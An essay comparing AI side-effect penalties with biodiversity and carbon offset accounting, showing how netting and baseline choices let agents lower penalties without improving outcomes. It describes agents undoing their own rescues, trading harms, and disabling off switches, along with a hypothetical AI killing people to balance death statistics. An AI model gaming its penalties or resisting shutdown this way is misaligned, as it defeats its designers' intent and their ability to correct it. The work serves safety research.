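# Penalties on Net Change in AI Safety: Perverse Offsetting and the Record of Biodiversity and Carbon Offsets

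## Side-effect penalties and environmental offsets: the two ideas explained

A side-effect penalty is an amount subtracted from an artificial agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. AI safety researchers proposed these penalties, also called impact penalties or impact regularizers, to keep an agent with a narrow task from changing much else. An environmental offset is a gain for nature or the climate, such as a restored wetland, that compensates for damage elsewhere. Offset policies date back to the 1970s in the United States and now apply to companies in many countries.

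Side-effect penalties and environmental offsets come from different fields, but both measure change in the world against a baseline state and penalise or charge someone according to the result. Problems start with netting, which lets gains cancel losses before the penalty or charge is set. Someone can then reduce the penalty or charge without making the world better, or even while making it worse.

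### Penalising an agent for side effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as it can find. If the designer's reward formula leaves something out, training gives the agent no reason to protect it.

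*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible harm. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to protect the rest, so the agent may cause major damage for a tiny advantage in its task.

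*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into two parts to show which is harder to write. The task part covers what the agent should achieve, and it is relatively easy to write because designers already have the task in mind. The environment part covers how the agent should behave whatever its task, so it has to deal with everything else that might happen. A general penalty is a crude substitute for the environment part. It relies on people having already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so that a large, arbitrary change to a furnished room, for example, is more likely to spoil it than improve it. Some changes are still improvements, and a great many don't matter.

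Most proposals fit a general form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out at the AI company DeepMind. At every step the agent receives

**total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)**

Here d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The scale factor β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task.

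Krakovna and colleagues explained the balance with a vase and an omelette. To use invented figures, suppose an agent earns 10 points for crossing a room and loses one point per step. The direct route takes four steps and breaks a vase, scoring 6, while the detour takes six steps and scores 4. Without a penalty, the agent takes the direct route and breaks the vase. If the broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 and β is 3, the direct route scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the agent takes the detour. Now suppose the same agent can earn 10 points by making an omelette, and the broken eggs also count as a deviation of 1. Making the omelette scores 10 − 3 = 7 and leaving the eggs alone scores 0, so the agent breaks the eggs, as it should. With these figures, any β between 2 and 10 gets both cases right, since a lower β is too small to protect the vase and a higher one stops the agent from making the omelette.

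A designer has to choose the baseline and the deviation measure as well as β. The baseline might be the agent's starting state or a counterfactual, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure matters just as much. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the room. Krakovna and colleagues examined a measure based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Under that measure, breaking one vase incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to it. They proposed instead to count how many possible states the agent has made unreachable or harder to reach, compared with the baseline.

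The idea is slightly older than this formula. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a manuscript dated 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered an AI far more capable than people. Read literally, a goal such as curing one person's cancer is compatible with killing the patient. They proposed leaving the simple goal unchanged and subtracting a penalty for impact, U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R the impact and μ the scale factor. Their baseline was the world in which the attempt to switch the AI on had failed. To make that world well defined, they imagined the start signal passing through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. The AI would then compare the two worlds on millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, on the theory that it could not gain great power without disturbing some of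 them.

They worried about how to set μ. One could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But a million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. They thought that in many cases there might be no safe value at all. The omelette example has a wide range of workable values, between 2 and 10, only because its figures are invented.

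Amodei and colleagues cited earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" and presented the problem to machine learning researchers as ready for experiments. They suggested a limited budget of impact as another way to apply the idea. They also noted that side effects are a proxy for the real concern, negative externalities (the economists' term for costs that fall on others), so there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

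The problem has since appeared in practical tasks done by agents built on language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An agent might answer a customer's email as asked but also comment on a linked internal ticket. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting, account for much of this; on the unambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the rates may have changed. The benchmark checks every change against a list of permitted ones, so a helpful extra change cannot cancel a harmful one. However, it is a test, not a penalty used in training. As *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026)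 observes, researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents at the evaluation stage, whereas side-effect penalties come from reinforcement learning.

### Offsets, credits and no net loss

Environmental policy has its own way of pricing externalities such as pollution and habitat loss. Maron, von Hase and colleagues, in *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, describe a fixed order of steps that ecologists call the mitigation hierarchy: avoid, minimise, restore, offset. A company that wants to open a quarry should first look for a site where it would not harm wildlife. If it can't find one, it should reduce the damage, perhaps by moving the access road, and then repair what it can on site. It may use an offset, a gain of the same kind somewhere else, only for the harm that remains. The British government's *Nationally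 significant infrastructure projects biodiversity gain statement for ports* likewise makes compensation the "last resort", after avoidance and mitigation.

The usual goal of offsets is no net loss, which means that their gains at least equal the losses from development. Maron and colleagues count a gain as making up for a loss only if it goes to the same species or ecosystem, is at least as large, and lasts as long, which for most building work means forever.

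Some offsets create a gain by restoring degraded land. Others, called averted-loss offsets, protect habitat that would otherwise have disappeared, so their gain is measured against a counterfactual. Suppose there are two forests of 100 hectares each. A developer clears 50 hectares of one and pays to protect the other, which would otherwise have lost 50 hectares to farming. Together the forests end up with 150 hectares, the same as if there had been no development and no offset. The project therefore causes no net loss relative to the counterfactual, but it shows a loss of 50 hectares against a fixed baseline of the 200 hectares that existed at the start.

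Nobody can observe the forest that farming would have left, so someone has to estimate it. A more pessimistic estimate makes the gain from protection look larger and reduces the area that the developer must protect. Maron and colleagues identify this as an incentive to overstate the expected decline. They also note that protecting the second forest produces no additional gain if the farmers would have had to compensate for clearing it.

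Offsets depend on additionality. A gain is additional if it would not have occurred without the offset payment. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025), on the voluntary carbon market, describes projects that fail this condition. They already had state-backed financing and the support of renewable energy mandates, and developers would probably have built them anyway. Paying for such a project does not reduce emissions, even if the project runs well.

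Carbon offsetting applies the same logic to greenhouse gases. In theory, an organisation funds cheaper reductions elsewhere instead of cutting its own emissions (Giles and Coglianese, 2025, *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*). It does this by buying credits, which are tradable certificates for a claimed gain, such as one tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted. Biodiversity has no such natural unit, because a pond and a hedgerow have no common measure, so regulators construct one.

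In England, developers must leave habitats at least 10% better than before the development, according to the government guidance *Understanding biodiversity net gain*. They must look first to their own site, then to land elsewhere, and buy credits from the government only as a last resort, though small developments may now consider land elsewhere from the start. A companion guide, *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric*, explains that habitats are measured in biodiversity units, which combine size, type, condition and strategic significance. In its example, a developer who builds on a site's woodland must provide 20 units plus another 2 for the required gain, while one who builds on modified grassland must provide 8 plus 0.8. This difference is meant to steer building towards the grassland, so the offset rule also encourages avoidance.

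### The same bookkeeping, side by side

In England the developer usually hires the ecologist who does the measuring, and the local planning authority reviews the result. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) describes how carbon project developers also hire the auditors who validate their projects. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability in the VCM* (2025) found that the organisations that set carbon standards both write the rules for issuing credits and collect revenue on the credits issued, and that some developers had written the methods for crediting their own projects.

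| | Side-effect penalty | Biodiversity offset | Carbon offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | A reference state, such as the world had the agent done nothing | The habitat before development, or the decline expected without the project | The emissions expected without the project |
| **Unit of account** | The deviation, multiplied by β | In England, the biodiversity unit | The credit, such as one tonne of carbon dioxide |
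| **Who measures** | The training program; in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the AI itself | In England, usually an ecologist whom the developer hires, with review by the planning authority | Auditors whom the project developer hires |
| **Who gains from a favourable number** | The agent, which keeps more reward | The developer, who owes less compensation | The project developer, who has more credits to sell, and the standard setter, who earns on them |

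There are two ways to exploit such accounts. One is undoing, in which an agent reverses the effects of its own earlier actions to lower its penalty. Suppose a cleaner is paid on the basis of a photograph of the tidy room, but loses some of that pay for every object that isn't where it was that morning when the day ends. The cleaner would earn the most by tidying up, taking the photograph and putting the mess back. Slides by Krakovna (2019) give an equivalent example for an artificial agent, which rescues a vase from a dog and then undoes the rescue. AI researchers call this behaviour "offsetting", but "undoing" is less likely to be confused with environmental offsetting.

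Undoing an effect is often harmless or welcome. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again, since the wind might otherwise knock over a vase indoors. Opening the door was only a means to the shopping. Undoing becomes perverse when the agent reverses the result that the task was meant to achieve.

The other way is harm trading, which means causing one harm and counting a benefit elsewhere against it. Suppose a removal firm cracks a customer's mirror and then washes the windows. If the contract holds the firm liable only for a drop in the total value of the house, and the clean windows add as much value as the crack took away, the firm owes nothing even though the mirror is still cracked. An environmental offset is a permitted form of harm trading. The order of steps and the requirement that gains be of the same kind are meant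 to prevent abuse of such trades. Undoing or harm trading is called perverse offsetting when it lowers the penalty and defeats the penalty's purpose.

A thought experiment in *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, combines the two ideas. An AI under orders to change the world as little as possible cures cancer, then keeps the world's annual death statistics constant by killing other people. Their deaths cancel out the lives saved because the statistic does not distinguish one person from another.

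The comparison between agents and companies is an analogy that needs testing. In a small simulated world, a program can find the exact baseline by rerunning the episode without the agent, but no one can observe what would have happened to a forest without the development. Companies can also influence the rules. Maron and colleagues report that developers are often heavily involved in designing the offset policies that will bind them. A simulated agent in a room with a vase cannot do this, but a more capable agent might. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an AI able to modify itself could alter the probability estimates it uses to calculate its own penalty. The analogy is useful in practice only if the same accounting feature, such as a counterfactual baseline or unrestricted netting, produces the same kind of gaming in both settings. Gaming here means improving the measured account without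 improving what it is supposed to track.

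## Theory: why a penalty on net change can pay an agent to undo its own work

The designer of a side-effect penalty must choose the baseline state in the formula task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state). Some baselines give the agent a reason to interfere with what people are doing. Others give it a reason to undo its own work once it has collected the reward. Still others remove that reason but create a different fault.

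### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well when only the agent can change things, because every difference from the start is the agent's doing. When other people are also making changes, the agent is also penalized for theirs.

Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant to show the result. A dish moves one square along a conveyor belt with each action the agent takes, and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent touches the dish. The penalty counts an eaten dish as a lasting difference from the starting state, even though the customer ate it, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Stopping changes that others cause is called interference. It also appeared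 in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where agents had a reason to destroy newly generated patterns because doing so brought the world closer to its initial layout.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the idea into a test. The test removes the task reward, so the agent's only reward comes from the side-effect term. If any policy then gets more reward than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the term creates an incentive to interfere.

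Their smallest example has two states, which one can read as a plate with food on it and the same plate empty. By default, someone eats the food. The agent gets a bonus for every goal it could still reach later. While the food is there, it can reach both "food on the plate" and "empty plate", but after someone eats the food, it can reach only "empty plate". The agent gets more reward by stopping the person from eating whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), where F(0) is the probability that a later task needs the food, F(1) is the probability that it needs the empty plate, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, the agent would let the person eat only if a later task were 100 times as likely to need the empty plate as the food.

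The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state the world would be in at the same moment if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. For Armstrong and Levinstein, doing nothing meant that the AI had never been turned on, while Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a do-nothing action, equivalent to being off for one step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two definitions differ slightly, since an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

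The inaction baseline is harder to define when outcomes depend on chance. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into the agent's room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the accident happen in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. A baseline that averages over both possibilities matches neither outcome. They suggest comparing the agent's world with the particular world that chance would have produced had the agent done nothing. A simulator can do this by reusing the same random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

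At each step, the stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing on its latest move. The customer still eats the sushi in this baseline, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The two inaction baselines lead to different penalties for a change that the agent has already made.

### The vase on the belt, in numbers

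Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the same kind of belt, and it breaks if it reaches the end. The episode lasts 20 steps. The agent receives 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put.

If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. The inaction baseline therefore comes to contain a broken vase, and the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. For simplicity, let the penalty be 1 point for every step the vase is off the belt. Suppose the agent takes the vase off in step 1. If it leaves the vase off for all 20 steps, it scores 50 − 20 = 30. If it instead walks round the vase and pushes it back on in step 5, the vase has been off for only four steps, and the agent scores 50 − 4 = 46. The vase then travels to the end of the belt and breaks, as it would have without the agent.

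Lowering the penalty does not remove the incentive to put the vase back unless the penalty falls to zero. Let p be the penalty per step, which is β times the deviation. Keeping the vase off scores 50 − 20p, and putting it back scores 50 − 4p. The agent has already earned the 50 points, so they appear in both scores and don't affect the choice. Putting the vase back scores 16p more, which is positive whenever p is.

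| Penalty per step (p) | Keep the vase off | Put it back | Never touch it | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Keeping it off and putting it back tie |
| 0.01 | 49.80 | 49.96 | 0 | Putting it back |
| 1 | 30 | 46 | 0 | Putting it back |
| 10 | −150 | 10 | 0 | Putting it back |
| 15 | −250 | −10 | 0 | Never touching it |

The vase breaks at every positive value of β. If β is small, the agent rescues the vase and then destroys it, and if β is very large, the agent doesn't rescue it at all. In the earlier example of the vase and the omelette, any β between 2 and 10 gave the right behaviour, but no value does here. Tuning β therefore can't fix the problem, which lies in another part of the formula. Discounting doesn't help either, because it shrinks the later penalties but leaves them above zero.

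The result depends on the agent losing no points for moving. If it lost 1 point for each of the four moves needed to put the vase back, undoing would gain it 16p points and lose it 4, so any p below 0.25 would keep the vase safe. But this protection would come from the effort of undoing, so it would disappear wherever undoing is easy.

The incentive to undo the rescue also depends on the penalty counting the rescue as a deviation. Krakovna explained why it often does in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Some deviation measures depend on how many steps it takes to reach a state. An agent beside an intact vase needs a few steps to break it, so the broken-vase state is slightly harder to reach than it would be if the vase were already broken. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, which leaves a deviation of roughly 0.05. Any positive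 deviation is enough, however small. A measure that penalizes only irreversible losses would put the deviation at zero, since the agent can still break the vase at any time, and the agent would gain nothing by undoing the rescue.

### Charging for each action once

Lindner and colleagues credit Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli with introducing the stepwise baseline to reduce undoing. With this baseline, the agent loses 1 point in step 1 for taking the vase off the belt, because the vase is still on the belt in the comparison world. In step 2, the comparison world is the one in which the agent took the vase off in step 1 and then did nothing in step 2. The vase is already safe in that world, so the deviation is zero from then until the end of the episode. Keeping the vase off scores 50 − 1 = 49.

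Under the stepwise baseline, putting the vase back on the belt counts as a new change. The vase is safe in the comparison world but heading for the end of the belt in the actual world, so the agent loses a second point and scores 50 − 1 − 1 = 48. With a general penalty p, the agent scores 50 − p if it keeps the vase off the belt and 50 − 2p if it puts it back. Keeping the vase off is better for any p above zero, and the rescue remains worthwhile until p reaches 50. The inaction baseline penalizes the agent for as long as the vase stays rescued, while the stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once.

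### Effects that arrive later

The second penalty in that sum assumed that the comparison included predicted future effects. The simplest stepwise baseline compares only present states, and a vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact. When the vase breaks a few steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on its latest move, so the breakage is already part of the baseline. The 2020 paper gives the more extreme example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome.

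The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing more. The program runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. After the agent drops the vase, it breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go. Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later.

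Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every future step and gave the step k moves ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ<sup>k</sup>. These weights add up to 1. If a vase breaks k steps from now and stays broken, the weights from that point on add up to γ<sup>k</sup>, so the agent receives that fraction of the full penalty. With γ at 0.99, it receives 98% of the penalty for a vase that will break in two steps and about 37% for one that will break in a hundred.

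Rollouts also cause problems. Lindner and colleagues note that the simulated agent takes its action and then does nothing, so an agent considering a jump is penalized for a fall even if it would have landed safely. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline always includes a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues observed, the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define a similar default for every task. The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

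Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy. In the 2020 paper, the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, so that it filters out events the agent didn't cause, and a bad default is not the agent's fault. That is reasonable for a bystander such as the agent in the sushi restaurant, but much less reasonable for a driver, whose job is to prevent the default outcome.

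### When undoing is the right thing to do

Krakovna said on AXRP that she had initially thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better than the inaction baseline. She later changed her mind because of the open door example in the 2020 paper, discussed earlier.

Once outside, the agent can either use an extra step to close the door or walk straight to the shop and let the wind break the vase indoors.

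Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of, say, 1 point when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts a broken vase. If the agent then walks on, it receives no further penalty, because the wind would also break the vase in the new baseline, where the agent does nothing from this step. If it closes the door instead, the vase survives, but the agent does not get its point back, so its total is still at least 1. The total rises to 2 if the deviation measure penalizes improvements as well as losses, because an intact vase differs from the broken one in the baseline. Either way, the agent has no reason to spend a step closing the door.

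The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. It compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left home, the door is shut and the vase is whole. Walking on and leaving the door open produces a lasting difference from that world, and closing the door prevents it.

The trouble is that both examples turn on the same feature. A charge that the agent can never win back protects the vase on the belt and leaves the one at home to break. A designer who wants the agent to clean up delayed effects must let it earn something by doing so, and an agent that can earn something by cleaning up can also earn it by destroying what it was asked to produce. With a deviation measure that charges for every change, the three baselines lead to the following behaviour:

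| | Takes the customer's sushi | Puts the rescued vase back | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Inaction** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Stepwise inaction, with rollouts** | No | No | No |
| **What the designer wants** | No | No | Yes |

The starting-state baseline protects the vase on the belt because the vase was whole at the start. The task in that example is itself an interference that the designer wants.

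The open door was only a means, whereas getting the vase off the belt was the purpose of the task. A penalty calculated only from two states of the world and the distance between them can't account for this difference.

### Letting the task reward protect the result

The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, which permits all undoing, and relies on the task reward to protect the results of the task. The designer has to specify the task anyway, and keeping the vase safe is part of it. But in the original vase environment, the agent received a reward for taking the vase off the belt and none for the vase staying off it.

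That reward was faulty even without a penalty. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version of the environment, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the 50 points each time. In the fixed version, a vase put back on the belt moves ahead of the agent, which can never catch up with it.

The proposed reward depends on the state instead of the act, giving 1 point at every step when the vase is intact, or off the belt, and 0 otherwise. To keep the earlier total of 50 points over 20 steps, suppose it gives 2.5 points for every step that the vase is off the belt. The penalty under the inaction baseline is still 1 point per step. Keeping the vase off now scores 20 × (2.5 − 1) = 30, and putting it back in step 5 scores 4 × (2.5 − 1) = 6. Keeping it off scores higher for any penalty below 2.5 points per step, so a range of values for β works, whereas none did under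 the one-off reward.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that the finished state may include side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it pursue that state regardless of them. In the example above, the agent has a surplus of 1.5 points for every step the vase is off the belt, so it would accept any further damage that carried a smaller penalty.

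They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. A controller rewarded in proportion to a chemical plant's output earns its reward hour by hour, so the designer can never say that the task is done and its results now need protection.

The remaining objection is that the remedy gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that earns points for as long as the vase is safe stops earning them when someone switches it off. With the figures above, it would lose 15 points if it were shut down after step 10. Under the one-off reward it would lose nothing, because it would already have received its 50. This seems the most serious of the three objections, since the problem comes from the remedy itself, whereas a designer can look for and correct a badly chosen reward level. However, any reward that an agent collects step by step has the same drawback, so the remedy adds a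 new risk only where the designer would otherwise have given the reward all at once.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, described a broader problem to Krakovna. People want a cure for cancer because patients would live longer and do things with the extra years. A reward function would have to list all those consequences to protect them from the penalty. Lindner and colleagues think this is impossible in all but simple tasks. Anything the designer leaves out has a reward of zero, so only the penalty affects how the agent treats it. Arbital's imaginary AI, which cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death statistics level, exploits this kind of omission. Krakovna agreed that specifying every good consequence would be difficult and wasn't sure it was feasible. She thought the agent might need information about human preferences to tell wanted consequences from unwanted ones.

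### Attempts at a baseline that can tell the difference

On AXRP, Krakovna mentioned the idea of using the inaction baseline until the agent completes its task and then resetting it. This handles both examples. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the new baseline is a world with a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The baseline has not yet been reset when the agent is on its way to the shop, so the agent still benefits from closing the door. She called the approach a bit "hacky" and said she had no good answer to what the right baseline is.

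Resetting the baseline fails when the unwanted effect begins after the task is complete. Filan devised a test case in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant that later pollutes, and the agent should clean up the pollution. If the baseline restarts on the day the plant opens, the pollution becomes part of the default world, and the agent has no incentive to clean it up, just as the stepwise agent had no incentive to close the door.

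Lindner and colleagues proposed using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a task with a definite goal state, the designer would use the graph to find the states that the goal leads to. The baseline would discourage the agent from disturbing those states and leave it free to undo everything else. Getting the vase off the belt causes the vase to survive, so the baseline would protect its survival. Being at the shop does not cause the door to be open, so the agent could close it. Of the ideas here, this comes closest to distinguishing means from results. But someone must supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

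Later work has mostly changed the penalty in other ways. *All's Well That Ends Well*, published in 2022, proves that the size of its penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency*, each step's penalty is based on the change in the agent's distance from the baseline, not the distance itself, so the agent loses points by moving away and regains them by moving back. Over a whole episode the intermediate amounts cancel. In the vase example, with the inaction baseline and no discounting, the total penalty is 1 point for keeping the vase off and zero for putting it back, which gives scores of 49 and 50. The gain from undoing has shrunk from 16 points to 1, but the agent still puts the vase back. It would also close the door, because it regains the same points for wanted and unwanted undoing.

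*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) assumes that the agent will learn its true objective only after a delay, and concludes that the agent should meanwhile stay able to pursue a wide range of plausible objectives. On this view, an agent that breaks a rescued vase makes a mistake, since someone may turn out to have needed it. But keeping options open is also what gave the agent in the meal example a reason to stop the person from eating, so some kind of baseline is still needed.

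Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise based on time. The agent chooses a whole plan for a limited number of steps, and the penalty compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent can then gain by reversing its recent changes but not its old ones. They want to avoid reversing old changes because other people may have made decisions that rely on them, and reversing them could do those people severe harm. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, an agent would have an incentive to reverse such changes anyway, including any it made before the penalty applied. Naiff and Goel acknowledge that their penalty misses effects that appear after the period ends, and that unwanted undoing remains possible within it, though they think this may not be too bad over a short period. But the vase example takes only 20 steps, so with a period of that length the agent would still break the vase.

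The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) considers all three baselines and chooses the stepwise one because it doesn't penalize inaction or penalize a single action more than once.

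## Theory: when a benefit elsewhere can cancel a harm

The baseline mostly determines whether an agent gains by undoing its work. Whether it gains by harm trading, which means compensating for one harm with a benefit elsewhere, depends on how the deviation measure combines several changes.

### Three ways to add up changes

Suppose an agent breaks a vase and mends a chair, and the designer scores the vase as −1 and the chair as +1. The size of the net sum is |−1 + 1| = 0. The sum of the sizes is |−1| + |+1| = 2. The sum of the losses alone is 1, because the chair is a gain.

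| What the agent does | Size of the net sum | Sum of the sizes | Sum of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mends the chair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does both | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The three rules give the same result for an agent that only breaks the vase. Under the net sum, that agent can then bring its penalty down to zero by mending a chair. An agent whose task was to mend the chair can likewise bring its penalty down to zero by breaking a vase, and Arbital's cancer-curing AI offsets its benefit in this way. A policy of no net loss penalizes an agent only when the total is negative, so an agent gains nothing by breaking a vase after mending a chair. However, it can still cancel the penalty for breaking a vase by mending a chair.

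Neither of the other two rules rewards harm trading. The chair adds to the penalty under the sum of the sizes but does not change it under the sum of the losses.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The two best-known deviation measures both work item by item. In relative reachability, the items are possible states of the world. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the expected value of γ<sup>N</sup>, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best policy and γ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Krakovna and colleagues define the deviation as the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

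**d<sub>RR</sub> = (1/|S|) × Σ<sub>s</sub> max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)**

They work through a world with two vases, A and B, that nobody can mend. It has four states: both whole, only A broken, only B broken, and both broken. With γ set to 1, reachability is either 1 or 0. In the example, B would have broken without the agent, but the agent saves B and breaks A. In the baseline, where only B is broken, the agent could still reach "only B broken" and "both broken". In the actual world, it can reach "only A broken" and "both broken". It has lost one of the four states and gained another, so the deviation is 1/4. If it had broken A and let B break as well, the deviation would also have been 1/4. Saving B therefore does not reduce the penalty for breaking A.

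Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. V<sub>r</sub> is the most reward the agent could collect from a given state if r were its goal:

**d<sub>AU</sub> = (1/|R|) × Σ<sub>r</sub> |V<sub>r</sub>(baseline) − V<sub>r</sub>(actual)|**

Here R is the set of auxiliary functions. If one function gives a reward of 1 for an intact vase and another gives 1 for a sound chair, then breaking the vase and mending the chair incurs a penalty of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, not 0. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also divides the total by what the agent could have attained by doing nothing, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten leaves the penalty unchanged. The auxiliary functions can be random. The idea is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay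 able to pursue the one its designers meant to give it.

Both formulas turn each difference into a positive number or zero before adding. A netting rule adds the differences first, so gains and losses cancel before it takes the size of the total.

### Whether to penalize gains

As published, relative reachability counts only losses and attainable utility counts absolute change. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can use either way of counting with either measure. Counting only losses seems like the obvious choice, because people don't object to improvements such as a mended chair.

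Turner and colleagues chose to penalize absolute change so that the penalty would apply when an agent disables its off switch. Suppose the operators will shut the agent down if it does nothing. After a shutdown it can't pursue any goal, so its attainable utilities in the baseline are low. Disabling the switch raises all of them. A loss-only penalty ignores this increase, while an absolute penalty counts all of it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the absolute penalty.

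Krakovna and colleagues tested the point in a small simulated world with the inaction baseline. Under both measures, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for absolute change left it alone. The result depended on shutdown ending the episode, and it did not hold in another environment where the interrupted agent only got stuck. They also warn that penalizing absolute change can discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

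Disabling the switch increases the agent's own power, while mending the chair benefits its owner. But both formulas measure what the agent could reach or earn, so a designer can't penalize one kind of gain and exempt the other just by changing how the formulas count differences.

### Why a single total misses a swap

Another approach measures how much the agent can control, using a quantity called empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions can carry about the future state. In a world without chance, it depends only on how many different states the agent can bring about. An agent that can bring about eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Amodei and colleagues considered limiting an agent's empowerment, on the theory that agents with more control tend to have larger side effects.

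A designer could instead penalize any fall in empowerment relative to the baseline, so that the agent avoids irreversible damage. Krakovna and colleagues object that the agent might replace the sushi dish on a conveyor belt with a vase. It would lose access to the states that involve the sushi but gain access to as many that involve the vase. If it can still reach eight states, its empowerment is still 3 bits, and it receives no penalty for destroying the sushi. Relative reachability would penalize the agent for every sushi state that had become unreachable.

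Any measure that is a single total shares this flaw with empowerment, because some swap will leave the total unchanged. An agent seeking the highest reward has a reason to find such a swap.

### Where harms can still cancel

Item-by-item counting separates only the things the designer listed separately. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty on the total mass of waste. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reaction gives off 10 kilograms of oxygen and another 6 kilograms of poison for the same output. The agent will choose the poison. Summing the losses doesn't prevent this, because waste is a single item and the substitution happens within it. Raising the scale factor doesn't prevent it either, because that only increases the poison's advantage until, eventually, the plant stops running.

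Splitting waste into oxygen and poison would fix this example, but finer lists create other problems. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment almost any action changes fine details, such as the exact weather. If each detail is an item, every ordinary movement incurs a large penalty, and the agent does best by doing nothing. Computing power also limits how detailed the list can be. Krakovna and colleagues compared every pair of states in their small grids. This is impractical in larger worlds, so they suggested using a representative sample of states instead.

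The penalty then misses some harms entirely. For instance, if none of the auxiliary reward functions depends on the vase, breaking it may not change any attainable utility. Relative reachability without discounting also omits any effect the agent could reverse. An agent that locks someone in a room but could unlock the door has made no state unreachable, so it incurs no penalty, however long the person is stuck there.

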